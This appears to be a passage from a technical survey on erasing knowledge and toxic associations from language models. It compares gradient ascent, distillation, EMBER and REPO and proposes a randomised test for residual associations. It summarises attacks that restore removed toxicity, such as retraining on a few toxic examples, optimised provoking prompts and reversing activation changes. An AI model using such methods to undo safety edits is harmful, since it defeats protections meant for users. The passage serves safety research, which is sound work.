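Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause's weights almost unchanged. The clause appeared to be gone, but training the network on unrelated clauses often brought it back. A removal method can therefore score perfectly on its target without erasing it.

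Distillation left no trace of the original encoding, but a distilled network still learned the clause in 17 epochs from examples of that clause alone. Quick relearning is therefore weak evidence of residue unless researchers compare it with how quickly a network that never had the knowledge learns it. Slow relearning can also mislead. The distilled networks failed to recover the clause from the complete training data, which included it, apparently because they had difficulty adding another clause.

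Kodama and colleagues also found that, during recovery, the weights moved almost entirely along the same line as during removal. They conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift does not explain the result well. A simpler explanation may be that all the inputs in a clause play the same role, so removal and retraining could each shift their weights by similar amounts, which would put both changes on the same line anyway. The experiment's setting is also very different from language, where concepts have no such sharp boundaries.

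### Knowledge in the embeddings

Most edits discussed so far change MLP or attention layers. But the residual stream begins with each token's embedding, which also carries knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives this as one reason removed knowledge returns.

Their method, EMBER, looks for directions that the embeddings of related tokens share. It writes the embedding of token t as

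eₜ = Y₁ₜz₁ + Y₂ₜz₂ + … + Yₖₜzₖ + error

where each z is a shared direction and each Y is the amount of it in that token. Most of the amounts are zero, so each direction belongs to a small group of tokens, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER selects directions that occur mainly in tokens from text about the unwanted concept, has a language model check them, and subtracts them from those tokens.

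Researchers removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, from two chat models, then fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 84% before any removal.

| Method | After removal (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22 | 47 |
| CRISP | 37 | 76 |
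| CRISP with EMBER | 27 | 52 |
| Direction removal with EMBER | 29 | 35 |

RMU and CRISP both fine-tune the model. The method in the last row instead removes concept-related directions from the MLP weights, as ProFS and GLOSS do for toxicity, and then edits the embeddings. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods that locate and edit knowledge are inherently more resistant to relearning than fine-tuning. The best evidence for removal on this question is that the located edit regained only 6 points after the same relearning, while the fine-tuned models with edited embeddings regained about 25.

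Whether EMBER would work for toxic associations is uncertain. It did the most harm to tokens with few uses outside the erased concept. After EMBER removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. A slur may have few other uses, so editing its embedding might be acceptable. But an association between a nationality and "lazy" involves two words that the model needs elsewhere, and neither word's embedding contains the link on its own. EMBER also leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged, because even small edits to it badly damaged the text the model generated.

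### REPO: training aimed at the stored representation

Supporters of training can reply that fine-tuning can target a model's internal representations as well as its output. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, which uses the same kind of preference pairs as DPO but tries to remove the differences in how the model internally represents toxic and harmless text. The paper's experiments concern toxicity itself.

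REPO attaches a small classifier, the discriminator, to the model's last block. For each token, the discriminator estimates the probability q that the token's internal state comes from a toxic continuation. Its loss is

L_dom = average of −log q over tokens in toxic texts and −log(1 − q) over tokens in harmless texts

The discriminator learns to make this loss small while the language model learns to make it large. The language model minimises

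α L_retain − (1 − α) L_dom

L_retain is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and edited models on harmless text, averaged over tokens, and α sets the balance. If the discriminator can't distinguish toxic from harmless states, the best it can do is output 0.5 for every token, which makes L_dom equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. The unembedding matrix computes the scores directly from these states, so a model with the same state in both cases would make the same predictions.

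The team trained GPT-2 and Gemma 2B on Lee and colleagues' pairs, comparing REPO with DPO and with NPO, a related method that focuses on making the rejected answers less likely. They tried to bring toxicity back by training on ten toxic examples, training on harmless examples, adding text optimised to provoke toxic output, and cancelling the average change that the original training had made to the models' internal states. The table shows toxicity scores on the provocative prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection.

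| Test | GPT-2 Medium: REPO | DPO | NPO | Gemma 2B: REPO | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.439 |
| Training on toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.461 |
| Training on harmless examples | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.453 |
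| Optimised provocation | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.347 | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.472 |
| Cancelling the average change | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.217 | 0.248 | 0.442 |

REPO has the lowest score in every test, but some of the toxicity it removes can be brought back. Prompts optimised to provoke toxic output made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model but had almost no effect on the REPO version. Retraining GPT-2 Medium on ten toxic examples brought back 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed, compared with 46% for DPO. In Gemma, the figures were 15% for REPO and 25% for DPO. Cancelling the average change each method had made brought back about a third of the toxicity in GPT-2 Medium for both methods.

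REPO achieved this gain without making the models worse on ordinary text. GPT-2 Small's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 28, and Gemma's accuracy on general knowledge questions did not change.

For a sample toxic text, REPO changed the model's internal states mainly at the toxic tokens and in the later layers, while DPO and NPO made smaller changes across many tokens. When the discriminator classified averages over short segments instead of single tokens, the changes spread out and the results got worse. With all three methods, activations changed more in neurons that point strongly toward or away from toxicity than in other neurons, but REPO changed the most toxic neurons much more than DPO or NPO did.

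REPO blurs the line between removal and fine-tuning, since it trains the model but targets its internal representations. But it does not erase toxic memories in the sense that advocates of removal intend. After REPO, as after DPO, the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the original vectors. Sepahvand and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to changes in how strongly these neurons fire.

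Fooling one discriminator also doesn't prove that the information is gone. With a simpler, linear discriminator, GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell only to 0.240, compared with 0.191 for the usual two-layer one. A more capable classifier might find information that the two-layer discriminator misses. The objective applies only to the last block, so earlier layers may keep toxic content that later layers cancel. None of the team's attacks reads those earlier layers the way Patil and colleagues did. REPO also used five times DPO's learning rate in both models and changed the weights more, and the size of that change may explain some of its resistance to relearning.

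### What would count as erasure of a toxic association

Researchers could base a test for toxic associations on Deeb and Roger's definition. They could invent 500 groups of people, randomly assign each group one of four insults, such as "lazy" or "obnoxious", and include text expressing these links in a model's pretraining data. After removing the associations, they would check what remains by rewording the prompts, reading the intermediate layers, and retraining the model on 400 of the groups before asking it about the other 100.

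Assigning insults to groups at random matters because toxic associations, unlike unrelated facts, are not independent. A model retrained to insult 400 groups will probably insult the others too, even if it retains nothing it originally learned about them. But it can match the other groups to their original insults more often than chance only if some of the original links have survived. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers out of 100, with a standard error of about 4, so 40 correct answers would be strong evidence that some links remain. Repeating the test on a model that had not previously been trained on the invented groups would provide a further check.

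Passing Deeb and Roger's test would still not prove erasure. They warn that the test could miss hidden facts if a method hides each one in a different part of the model, because learning to uncover some facts would then not uncover the rest. Removing toxic associations one at a time might hide them in this way, so it is important to read the intermediate layers as well.

Researchers have tested REPO against relearning and deliberate provocation, but their scores measure overall toxicity, not whether particular associations return. Further training after B-TAP largely restored harmful compliance. Pettyjohn's head-level edit is designed to suppress associations, not erase them, since it leaves the head's matrices intact.

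It is less clear whether edits to MLP layers erase toxic associations. The main results for Das and colleagues' deletion, ProFS and GLOSS are measurements of toxicity and text quality directly after the edit, which cannot show that the associations are gone. The closest evidence comes from work on removing facts, and it is mixed. Many answers could still be recovered after MEMIT edits, but removing directions along with embeddings held up well against relearning. A projection erases content from the layers it edits, but further training could still build on toxic content elsewhere in the model.
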